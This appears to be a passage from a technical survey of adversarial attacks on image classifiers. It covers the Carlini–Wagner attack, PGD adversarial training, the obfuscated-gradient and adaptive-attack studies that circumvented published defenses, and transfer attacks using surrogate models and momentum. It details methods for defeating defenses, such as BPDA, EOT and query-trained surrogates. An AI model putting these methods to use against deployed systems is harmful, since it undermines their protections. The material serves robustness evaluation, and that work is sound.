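- **L0.** Starting with every pixel free to change, the attack runs the L2 version and estimates how much each pixel's change contributed to lowering the loss. It restores the least useful pixel to its original value, fixes it there, and repeats until the L2 version fails. Carlini and Wagner count a color pixel once even if all three of its values change.
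- **L∞.** Penalizing only the largest change makes the search oscillate, because as one value shrinks another takes its place as the largest. The attack instead penalizes every change above a threshold. The threshold starts at 1 and falls by 10% each time all the changes fit below it, until the attack can't meet it.

### Logits against probabilities

Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on MNIST, using 1,000 attacks with randomly chosen targets. Attacks using the difference of logits always succeeded, with an average perturbation of 3.47. Attacks using cross-entropy also always succeeded, but with an average perturbation of 4.35. When the difference was computed from probabilities instead of logits, only 44% of attacks succeeded. These averages are higher than those in the paper's main results, so they are useful only for comparing the losses. Several losses based on probabilities failed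 far more often than cross-entropy, although Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven.

They explain the difference by following the straight line from an image to its adversarial example. The chosen class's logit rises almost evenly along this line, so one value of c can balance the loss against the perturbation size throughout. The class's probability, however, stays near zero for most of the distance and then climbs steeply. A loss based on this probability therefore needs an enormous c to start the search, but once the probability begins to climb, the same c leaves the perturbation's size with almost no effect on the optimization. For one such loss, the average c was a million.

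This explanation fits the probability losses better than it fits cross-entropy. While the chosen class is still unlikely, taking the logarithm undoes most of the flattening, so cross-entropy and the logit loss are nearly equal in the first row of the cat and dog table. That is probably why cross-entropy did reasonably well on ordinary networks. It failed on distilled networks because the probabilities had rounded to zero before the computer took the logarithm. L-BFGS worked on those networks once Carlini and Wagner gave it the logit loss, so the optimizer wasn't the problem.

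Attacks that use logits can still fail. The original version of JSMA computes gradients from logits but failed on distilled networks, because it gives the same weight to changes in every class's logit, including classes the network has no chance of predicting. FGSM also kept failing after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T, and they couldn't explain why.

### Results on ordinary and distilled networks

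C&W found an adversarial example in every attempt, on both ordinary and distilled networks. The table gives the average perturbation for randomly chosen targets. BIM is the iterative version of FGSM.

| Attack and norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W, L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| C&W, L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
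| C&W, L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |
| BIM, L∞ | 0.19 | Failed | 0.014 | Failed |
| FGSM, L∞ | 0.26 (42% succeeded) | Failed | 0.029 (51% succeeded) | Failed |

On ordinary networks, C&W's advantage over earlier attacks depended on the norm. Under L0, it changed 16 pixels on MNIST, while the two versions of JSMA changed 45 and 56. Under L∞, it barely improved on BIM. Under L2, DeepFool can't aim at a chosen class, so the fair comparison is with C&W's easiest target for each image. C&W's average perturbation was 1.36 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.11 and 0.85 for DeepFool. The CIFAR-10 network already misclassified about 20% of images, which need no perturbation, but excluding them would raise C&W's average only to about 0.21.

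The difference was largest on ImageNet, where Carlini and Wagner attacked Inception v3. With random targets, C&W always succeeded, with an average L∞ perturbation of 0.006, while FGSM succeeded 2% of the time. JSMA couldn't run because it compares all pairs of input values, and an ImageNet image has billions of them. Carlini and Wagner write that they could give an image any label by changing only the lowest bit of each value, a change of 1/255. Their average for random targets is about 1.5/255, so this can't have been true of every image.

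Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation adds almost no robustness. Their MNIST results support this, since raising the temperature from 1 to 100 had no effect on the average L2 perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the distilled network needed L2 and L∞ perturbations about 80% larger than the ordinary one, a bigger improvement than their conclusion suggests. Still, the L∞ perturbation was only 0.023, or about 6/255, and people had considered the defense strong because attacks failed against it outright.

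In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that attackers could evade the original defense and attributed its apparent success to gradient masking. They proposed a new version with an extra class for suspicious inputs. In their own tests on MNIST, an attack based on C&W could still evade the new version at some confidence settings.

### Cost and the 100% success rate

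C&W needs far more computation than the attacks before it. To compare the losses, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c per attack and ran 10,000 steps for each, for a total of 200,000 steps. FGSM takes one step. Much of this was a precaution, since Adam usually came close to its final result within 1,000 steps. They estimated that C&W was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 and L∞ attacks, but no attack took more than a few minutes per image. That is fast enough for altering a single image but too slow for training on fresh adversarial examples to be practical. Most software versions of C&W still default to 10,000 steps for each c, and Cinà and colleagues had to reduce this to fit their limit of 2,000 passes. Under that limit, some versions of C&W and DeepFool ranked among the weakest attacks.

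C&W's 100% success rate also differs from a rate at a fixed budget, because Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful "no matter how much change was required". The 100% shows only that the search always found an adversarial example, so the network's robustness has to be judged from the perturbation sizes. Their 42% for FGSM on MNIST has no budget either, because they searched for any ε that produced the chosen class. It can't be compared with the 89.4% that Goodfellow and colleagues measured for untargeted FGSM at ε = 0.25. FGSM's average perturbation covers only its successful attacks, so it leaves out the images that were hardest to attack.

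An attack's average perturbation doesn't determine its success rate at a given budget. The average of 0.023 on the distilled CIFAR-10 network is below the common budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. If nine images in ten needed a perturbation of 0.01 and the tenth needed 0.14, the average would be 0.023 and the success rate at 8/255 would be 90%. If half needed 0.006 and half needed 0.040, the average would be the same but the success rate would be 50%.

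The same caution applies to comparing the success rates of JSMA (0.45%) and C&W (100%) on the distilled MNIST network, since JSMA could change at most 112 pixels and C&W had no limit. The conclusion still holds, because even for the hardest target for each image, C&W changed an average of only 36 pixels, less than a third of JSMA's limit.

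## PGD, adversarial training and defenses that hid their gradients, 2017 to 2020

C&W was too slow to use in training, and networks trained on FGSM images still failed against iterative attacks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained networks on images made with projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative attack that starts from a random point. The networks kept much of their accuracy under every attack tested, and PGD became the usual test for new defenses. Many of those defenses did well against PGD only because it couldn't use their gradients to find adversarial images.

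### Projected gradient descent

PGD is a fixed-budget attack. Under an L∞ budget of ε, it works as follows:

1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to every value of the original image.
2. Run BIM from there, which repeatedly takes a signed gradient step and returns any value outside the limits to the nearest allowed value (the projection).
3. Restart from other random points, and count the attack as successful if any run fools the network.

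Only the random start and the restarts are new in PGD. Under L2, the attacker moves a fixed distance along the gradient rather than its sign, and shrinks the perturbation if it is longer than ε.

A classifier with only two input values shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the attacker may change the values by a and b, each by at most ε = 1, and the score of the correct class is

> s = 0.5 − a − b + 2ab.

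The classifier errs when s falls below zero. The slope of s is −1 + 2b for a and −1 + 2a for b. At the original input, (0, 0), both slopes are −1, so raising either value should lower s. FGSM takes one full step to (1, 1), where the term 2ab cancels the decrease and s is 0.5 again. Steps of 0.25 lower s to 0.125 and then to 0 at (0.5, 0.5), where both slopes are zero and the attack stalls on the decision boundary. Both attacks fail because they start at (0, 0) and always change a and b by the same amount. When a and b are equal, s equals 2(a − 0.5)², which is never negative.

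Starting from (0.1, 0) breaks the tie:

| Step | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0 | −0.35 |
| 5 | 1.00 | −0.25 | −0.75 |

On the third step, the slope for a is zero and the slope for b has changed sign, so b goes back down and the score crosses the boundary. On the fifth step, a would reach 1.10, so the projection returns it to 1.

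A random start doesn't always help. From (0.1, 0.05), the same attack keeps alternating between (0.35, 0.30) and (0.60, 0.55), and the score never drops below 0.01. This is why attackers restart PGD several times.

### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues treated attack and defense as two parts of one problem:

The goal of adversarial training is to find the weights that minimize the average, over all images, of the highest loss that any perturbation of size ε or less can cause.

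A fixed-budget attack holds the network's weights fixed and looks for the highest loss on one image. Adversarial training chooses the weights to keep that loss low. FGSM training does the same, but it approximates the attack with one crude step.

The formulation is attractive because a good solution protects against every attack within the budget, including ones not yet invented. If the highest possible cross-entropy for an image is below 0.69, the correct class keeps more than half the probability under every allowed perturbation, so no attack can succeed. But PGD finds a high loss that may not be the highest, so a network with a low loss under PGD has this protection only if PGD comes close to the worst case.

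Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on each batch of training images and then updated the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Under Danskin's theorem, a result in optimization, this update also lowers the worst-case loss if the perturbations maximize the loss and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. On CIFAR-10 they used seven PGD steps per batch, so each update needed about eight forward and backward passes instead of one.

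Network size also affected adversarial training. Small MNIST networks that could learn the original images well gave every image the same label when trained on PGD examples. For CIFAR-10, the researchers made a standard network ten times wider. The results fit Kurakin and colleagues' suspicion that their ImageNet network had been too small to learn from iterative examples.

### The "universal" first-order adversary

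To see how close PGD comes to the worst case, Mądry and colleagues took five examples from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random starting points. For each example, the runs ended at perturbations about as far apart as random points within the budget, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD. If so, a network that resists PGD would resist all such "first-order" attacks, which is why they called PGD a universal first-order adversary.

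The evidence supports a narrower claim, because restarts of one algorithm on one loss can give similar results and still miss the same perturbations. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist. They also studied only networks with usable gradients, so their experiment doesn't cover networks whose gradients are useless to an attacker. Even on their own MNIST network, more computation made the attack stronger. One run of 40 steps left 93.2% accuracy, while 20 runs of 100 steps, 50 times the computation, left 89.3%.

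The table shows the accuracy of the two trained networks under several attacks.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, one short run (40 or 7 steps) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| PGD, strongest version tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD with the C&W loss | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| PGD examples built on a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

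With ordinary training, the MNIST network had 6.4% accuracy under FGSM. Adversarial training worked less well on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory". The method also lowered the wide CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on original images, which was 95.2% with ordinary training.

Across the rows, iterative attacks did more damage than FGSM, more steps did more damage than fewer, and attacks using the network's own gradients did more damage than attacks built on a copy, as one would expect if the gradients are useful to the attacker. Later researchers have mostly confirmed the result. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as robust in practice, but adds that it scales poorly with model size, doesn't protect against other kinds of perturbation and lowers accuracy on unmodified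 inputs.

### Three ways to lose the gradient

These drawbacks gave researchers a reason to look for other defenses. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from one year of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers claimed white-box robustness but gave no mathematical guarantee. Seven of the defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, the study's term for gradient masking that results from a defense's own design. Athalye and colleagues describe three forms of obfuscated gradients and a way for attackers to overcome each.

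A gradient is shattered when an operation in the model has no derivative, or has one that is zero or numerically wrong. Suppose a defense rounds every image value to the nearest tenth before classifying. Moving a value from 0.42 to 0.43 leaves the rounded value at 0.4, so the derivative is zero, even though moving it to 0.46 would change the rounded value to 0.5. Attackers can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They run the image forward through the real model, including the rounding, but on the backward pass they treat the rounding as if it returned its input unchanged. If the loss has a slope of 2 with respect to the rounded value, the attacker uses 2 as the gradient instead of multiplying it by the rounding's derivative of zero.

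This works because the rounded image is close to the original. For other operations, the attacker uses any smooth function that behaves similarly. The gradients are approximate, so BPDA often needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute on the forward pass as well made the attack much weaker or completely ineffective, depending on the defense.

Stochastic gradients come from defenses that make random choices at test time, such as resizing the image by a random amount. The gradient for one random choice may be wrong for the next. An attacker can handle this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which computes the gradient for several random choices at each step and follows the average.

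Gradients can vanish or explode when a defense runs a long computation before classifying, for example by repeatedly adjusting the image. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the stages, and a hundred factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻³⁰. To avoid differentiating through the computation, an attacker can write the image as the output of a smooth function that only produces images the defense would leave unchanged, and search over that function's inputs. The attacker can also use BPDA to replace the computation on the backward pass.

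### How far the nine defenses fell

The table compares the accuracy under attack that each defense's designers reported with the accuracy Athalye and colleagues measured. A dash means their paper gives no directly comparable figure.

| Defense | What it does | Test set | Reported | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
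| Input transformations | Compresses or rebuilds the image | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects attacks from an input's distance to its neighbors | CIFAR-10 | – | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random neurons | CIFAR-10 | – | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image toward more probable images | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
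| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar generated one | MNIST | – | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | Trains on PGD examples | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains partly on another model's examples | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

Most of the attacks used an L∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. The budget was half that for cascade adversarial training, and it was measured in L2 for input transformations and Defense-GAN. Athalye and colleagues count the first six defenses as completely circumvented and Defense-GAN as partially circumvented. The designers of local intrinsic dimensionality had told Athalye and colleagues that it wasn't meant as a defense, though the designers' own paper had argued that attackers would find it hard to evade.

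The attack on Defense-GAN succeeded 45% of the time. Athalye and colleagues showed that the defense's image generator can produce adversarial examples, which a perfect version of the defense would pass to the classifier unchanged. The real defense reproduces images imprecisely, and this interfered with the attack, so the remaining accuracy of 55% is weak evidence of robustness.

The paper on random resizing called a stronger attack, one that accounts for many random choices, "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues later carried out such an attack using EOT, and in every case they made the network give a label they had chosen. They counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

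Thermometer encoding made adversarial training less effective. Its designers combined the two and reported 80% accuracy against a white-box attack they had built for the encoded inputs. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% of PGD training alone. The network had trained on a weak attack and hadn't learned to resist a strong one. The original results already contained a sign that this white-box attack was weak, because adversarial examples built on a different network lowered accuracy further, to 67%.

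Athalye and colleagues list this among five signs that a gradient-based attack isn't working properly:

- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative attack.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.
- The attack doesn't reach 100% success even with no limit on the perturbation.

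A defense can mask its gradients without showing any of these signs. Athalye and colleagues therefore also asked for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs after the defense is complete and with full knowledge of how it works.

### Thirteen defenses that had already faced adaptive attacks

Researchers took this advice. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of new defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then circumvented all thirteen defenses they chose from leading conferences, although almost all the original papers had included an adaptive attack. They chose the defenses to cover a variety of ideas, so the result doesn't show how often defenses fail in general, but they didn't drop any defense after seeing the results.

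The k-winners-take-all defense masks gradients on purpose. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which outputs are largest, so the loss jumps from one flat level to another and the gradient describes only the current level. Combined with adversarial training, the defense had a reported accuracy of 50.0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step, which smoothed out the jumps and reduced accuracy to 0.16%. The network is deterministic, so averaging gradients can be useful against more than just randomized defenses.

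A second defense detects adversarial examples by adding noise to the input and measuring how the logits change. It works on standard attacks because their results are unusual. PGD makes the network abnormally confident in the wrong label, while C&W stops so close to the decision boundary that a little noise can change the predicted label. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for a perturbation that made the logits match those of an ordinary image from another class. Once they also averaged over the noise, the attack always fooled the classifier, and the defense's detection rate fell from the originally reported 71.4% to zero.

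Other failures were closer to programming errors. A defense based on error-correcting codes combined many small classifiers and reported 57% accuracy at ε = 0.031 and almost 40% at ε = 0.5. At ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn any image uniformly gray, so something had to be wrong with the attack. The code took logarithms and exponentials one after another, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues brought accuracy below 20% by removing the unnecessary operations and switching to the C&W loss. They then reduced it to less than 5% by attacking each of the nine wrong classes in turn, restarting five times, and accepting any adversarial example found along the way.

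Large logits also made another defense harder to attack. It replaced the usual training loss and, much like defensive distillation, produced a highest logit near 0 and others near −200. Dividing the logits by a constant, which had helped against distillation, only lowered accuracy from 24% to 18%. The defense classifies an image by comparing the network's output with a fixed target point for each class. When Tramèr and colleagues directly minimized the output's distance to a wrong class's target point, accuracy fell below 0.5%.

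All the techniques Tramèr and colleagues used were already known. Many of the papers proposing the defenses had taken an attack that broke some earlier defense and run it without adapting it to the new one. Others attacked only part of the system. For example, a defense that compresses images before classifying them had been tested only on adversarial examples built without the compression step. An attack on the complete system needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels on MNIST, about the same as for an undefended network. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single attack would have been enough to break all thirteen defenses, and that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

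### Checks for a failed attack

It is easier to automate the search for signs that an attack has failed. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, developed six checks, each with a suggested remedy:

| What went wrong | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or can't be computed | BPDA |
| Noisy gradient | Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more | Average over the noise |
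| Wrong image returned | An earlier step fooled the model but the final image doesn't | Keep the best image found |
| Attack stopped too early | The loss is still improving in the last ten steps | More steps or a different step size |
| Attack aimed at a substitute | The image fools the substitute but not the defended model | Include the whole defense |
| Search got stuck | The attack fails even without a limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

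The third failure was a fault in the attack software. PGD produces a series of images, and an earlier one may fool the model even if the last one doesn't. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, always returned the last image. Robustness measured with these versions could therefore be too high, even for an ordinary model.

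They tried the checks on seven published defenses, using 100 test images for each. Reported accuracies between 32% and 95% fell to 9% or less after the suggested fixes. In one case, increasing PGD steps from 10 to 100 was enough to reduce accuracy from 48% to 0%. No check found a problem for an ordinary network, which had 0% accuracy under PGD, or for an adversarially trained one, which had 48%.

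The k-winners-take-all defense still had 9% accuracy after the fixes, and two of the checks still flagged a problem. The warning was useful because Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced the accuracy of a network with this defense to almost zero by averaging across ten times as many noisy copies.

The results also suggest that attacks need tuning by hand. Pintor and colleagues ran an automatic version of PGD, which adjusts its own step size, against a defense that rejects suspicious inputs. The attack reduced accuracy to 3% with a cross-entropy loss, but only to 68% with a loss based on logits. The logit loss had worked better against another defense, distillation.

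When Pintor and colleagues applied the automatic attack to six newer models with strong reported robustness, every model triggered the last check. Even with no limit on the perturbation, the attack failed on two to five of ten images for five of the models, and on all ten for the sixth. An unlimited attack should always succeed, so these failures must come from the attack's search. They make the measured robustness uncertain, but they don't show that a better attack would succeed within the normal perturbation limit. Pintor and colleagues also warn that a model that triggers none of the checks may still be vulnerable to a stronger attack.

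### Masking after 2020

Gradient masking can also appear in models that were not designed as defenses. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in ordinarily trained classifiers for voting data, caused by the same rounding of probabilities that had protected distilled networks. A modified loss based on logits fixed the problem.

Similar problems have appeared with newer defenses. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, says the understanding of gradient masking is "still evolving". It cites work showing that masking can inflate the measured robustness of TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, under some training settings. It also cites incorrect gradients in tests of diffusion-based purification, where an image generator cleans the input before classification.

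Adaptive attacks can still show whether a defense does more than mask its gradients. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defenses that compress and reconstruct an image to remove the perturbation. Under adaptive attacks, the accuracy of one method collapsed, while another that produces more realistic images lost little accuracy. Against the more realistic method, the attack using the true gradients was usually the strongest or close to it. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, however, an attack using approximate gradients sometimes did better, which suggests some gradient masking.

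### The reinforcement learning claim of 2026

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by trial and error. In ordinary training, the loss measures how far the network's probability for the correct label is from what it should have been. In their method, the network picks a label, half the time at random, and receives a reward if it is right. On CIFAR-10, a small network trained this way kept 55.8% accuracy under L2 PGD with a budget of 7, compared with 5.0% after ordinary training. Accuracy on original images fell from 90.7% to 88.5%.

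The researchers also combined each kind of training with adversarial training and ran other attacks on all four networks. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | Reinforcement learning | Ordinary + adversarial | Reinforcement learning + adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 PGD, ε = 7 | 5.0% | 55.8% | 5.0% | 48.6% |
| Same attack, built on the ordinary network | 5.8% | 8.3% | 9.5% | 30.9% |
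| L∞ PGD, ε = 8/255 | 13.4% | 15.8% | 25.1% | 38.5% |
| L∞ PGD, ε = 16/255 | 0.3% | 4.2% | 1.4% | 8.5% |
| AutoAttack | 11.6% | 12.0% | 19.6% | 32.4% |

For reinforcement learning alone, these results show gradient masking. Adversarial examples built on the ordinary network reduced accuracy to 8.3%, while the attack using the network's own gradients reduced it to 55.8%. Raising the L2 budget from 1 to 7 lowered accuracy only from 70.1% to 55.8%.

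The L∞ results show that the L2 attack missed most of the adversarial examples. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 16/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 size of about 3.5, so the L2 budget of 7 allowed every perturbation available to the L∞ attack at 16/255. That L∞ attack reduced accuracy to 4.2%. If both tests used the same trained network, as the descriptions suggest, its true robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 7 is at most 4.2%. For the same reason, the combined network's true robust accuracy is at most 8.5%, not 48.6%.

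Zou and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning alone makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't remove them. They still see a practical benefit, because attackers would need a more sophisticated method than standard PGD. Athalye and colleagues had rejected this kind of argument in 2018, saying that a model is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. In this case, PGD with signed steps is enough, so attackers don't need a more sophisticated method.

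The combined network is harder to judge. It kept its lead over ordinary adversarial training under L∞ PGD and AutoAttack, and some of that lead may be real. But the network it was compared with was trained on FGSM examples at 3/255, a weak form of adversarial training. The much larger PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues had kept 45.8% accuracy at 8/255. On CIFAR-100, a similar test set with 100 classes, the lead under AutoAttack shrank to about one percentage point. The combined network also shows a sign of masking, because its accuracy fell to 22.6% on L2 examples built on the ordinary adversarially trained network, less than half its accuracy under the direct L2 attack.

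To explain the effect, Zou and colleagues measured how the gradient changes during an attack. On the ordinary network, gradients at successive steps pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. After reinforcement learning, the similarity was about −0.2 and the gradients were much smaller. They also proved that small, inconsistent gradients limit PGD's progress. The proof covers only PGD's path, so it doesn't rule out adversarial examples elsewhere within the budget. A negative similarity can also mean the steps are too long. In the two-value example, the attack that bounced back and forth had nearly opposite gradients at successive steps, although a different starting point led to an error.

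*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) gives another reason not to infer robustness from such measurements. Durgule recorded PGD attacks on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, using 3,000 images for each network. Adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracy had similar gradient directions and average losses during the attack. The number of steps before the first error distinguished these networks better.

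Zou and colleagues' tests therefore don't rule out gradient masking in the combined network. AutoAttack adjusts its step size automatically, but it wasn't designed for networks trained by reinforcement learning, and the researchers leave attacks designed for such networks to future work. Because the gradients are unstable, an obvious attack to try is averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of the image, as Tramèr and colleagues did against k-winners-take-all.

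## Attacks that carry over to other models, 2013 to 2019

The strongest attacks described so far use the target model's weights to compute gradients. An attacker without them can train or download a surrogate model for the same task and use its gradients instead. This works only if adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an example built on one model also fools another.

### The first tests on small models

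Szegedy and colleagues found that attacks transfer between models in the same 2013 study that introduced the L-BFGS attack. They trained two small networks with different layer sizes on half of the 60,000 MNIST training images, and a third, with the same layer sizes as one of the first two, on the other half. For each network, they found the smallest perturbations that made it misclassify every test image, then tested the other two networks on the perturbed images. They also tried enlarging each perturbation without changing its direction. The table shows, for each pair of networks, the error rate of each on images perturbed to fool the other. Perturbation sizes are root-mean-square changes in pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

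| Surrogate and target | Smallest perturbations, about 0.06 | Enlarged to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same half, different layer sizes | 6.3% and 26.2% | 96% and 98% |
| Different halves, same layer sizes | 5.9% and 8.2% | 27% and 43% |
| Different halves, different layer sizes | 5.1% and 8.2% | 22% and 50% |
| Random noise of the same size | 2.2% to 2.6% | 2.6% to 2.8% |

A minimum-norm attack stops just past the surrogate's decision boundary, so a target model whose boundary lies slightly farther away still classifies the image correctly. A larger perturbation often moves the image past both boundaries. A low transfer rate for a minimum-norm attack may therefore result more from its small perturbations than from differences between the two models.

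The error rates in another of their comparisons can overstate transfer because they include images that the target model already got wrong. One heavily regularized linear classifier misclassified 21% to 25% of the adversarial examples built to fool three networks with hidden layers, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unmodified training images, so almost nothing had transferred.

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) extended the tests to models that aren't neural networks. A decision tree, for example, compares input values with thresholds. Its output is constant between thresholds and jumps at them, so it has no useful gradient. An attacker can still use gradients against such a model by computing them on another model and transferring the resulting adversarial examples.

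The researchers first trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 MNIST images. Adversarial examples transferred between logistic regression models, which are linear, at least 94% of the time, and between deep networks at least 49% of the time. The researchers then tested transfer between different kinds of model. A support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to keep its boundary far from the training examples, misclassified 91% of the examples built on logistic regression, and a decision tree misclassified 87%. The deep network was the most resistant, misclassifying between 0.8% and 38% of examples depending on which kind of model they were built on. Five models voting together still misclassified 44% of the examples built on logistic regression.

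These rates depend on large perturbations, with ε at 0.25 or 0.3 for FGSM. They also aren't fully comparable, because the average L1 perturbation was about 1% for the attack on decision trees and 11.5% for the attacks on the deep network, logistic regression and support vector machine.

An attacker who can query the target doesn't need labeled training data. Papernot and colleagues chose images, had the target label them, and trained a surrogate on those labels. They also used this method against commercial services. The overview *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) points out that an attacker who trains a surrogate on unrelated data depends partly on luck. Training the surrogate to imitate the target helps because adversarial examples transfer more often when the two models' decision boundaries are similar.

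### ImageNet, chosen labels and ensembles

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested whether attacks also transfer between large networks with 1,000 classes. It used three ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, and attacked 100 images that all five classified correctly.

Untargeted examples built on one network made the others misclassify 61% to 95% of the images, while random noise of the same size caused errors on only 14% to 33%. However, the perturbations had a root-mean-square change of about 23 on the 0–255 scale, more than the maximum of 16 that an L∞ budget of 16/255 allows. When the researchers reduced the change to between 1.2 and 1.6, the examples still fooled the network they were built on every time, but the other networks misclassified at most 16% of the images.

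Targeted examples rarely transferred. Other networks often misclassified them, but gave the attacker's chosen label at most 4% of the time. When untargeted examples built on VGG-16 fooled two networks, both gave the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases, far more often than if they had chosen randomly among the 999 possible wrong labels.

Liu and colleagues tried to make the chosen label transfer by attacking four networks at once and testing the result on a fifth. They searched for a perturbation that raised the average probability the four networks assigned to the chosen label. The fifth network gave that label for 11% of images when it was GoogLeNet, 24% when it was VGG-16, and 38% to 46% when it was a ResNet. The ResNets may have been easier targets because two of the four attacked networks were also ResNets.

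The perturbations in this test were larger, with a root-mean-square change of about 30. Single-network attacks with changes of about 31 produced the chosen label on another network at most 5% of the time, so size doesn't explain the improvement. For untargeted attacks, the ensemble allowed smaller perturbations. With a change of about 17, the held-out network classified at most 6% of the images correctly.

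### Momentum and overfitting to the surrogate

Iterative attacks are stronger than FGSM on the network whose gradients they use, but Kurakin and colleagues found in 2016 that they transfer less often. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, attributed this to overfitting. An attack can exploit peculiarities of the surrogate that the target doesn't share, just as a network can memorize its training images and do badly on new ones.

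Their remedy, MI-FGSM, changes one part of BIM. Instead of following the sign of the current gradient, it follows the sign of a running total:

> running total = μ × previous running total + gradient ÷ sum of the gradient's absolute values
>
> new image = current image + (ε/T) × sign(running total)

T is the number of steps, and μ sets how much of the previous total the attack keeps. Setting μ to 0 gives BIM. Transfer was best with μ near 1, which adds up all the gradients so far. The division keeps an unusually large gradient from dominating the total.

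Suppose the scaled gradient for one image value is 3, −1, 2 and −2 over four steps, in some small unit. BIM moves the value up, down, up and down, so it ends where it started. With μ = 1, the running total in MI-FGSM is 3, 2, 4 and 2, so MI-FGSM raises the value at every step, by the full ε in total.

The table gives success rates for untargeted examples built on Inception v3 with ε = 16/255 and, for the iterative attacks, ten steps. All the networks had classified the 1,000 original images correctly.

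| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| BIM | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Across all four surrogates, BIM transferred worse than FGSM for 10 of the 12 pairs of ordinary networks, and MI-FGSM transferred better than both for all 12. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) later reported the same order on seven ordinary target networks, including four vision transformers, a newer type of network.

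Two observations support the overfitting explanation. As the number of steps rose from one to ten, BIM's transfer rate gradually fell while MI-FGSM's stayed high. Liu and colleagues had also mapped the networks' predictions around one image and found a small hole where VGG-16 was wrong, inside the region it otherwise classified correctly. The other four networks had no such hole, so an adversarial example inside it wouldn't transfer to them.

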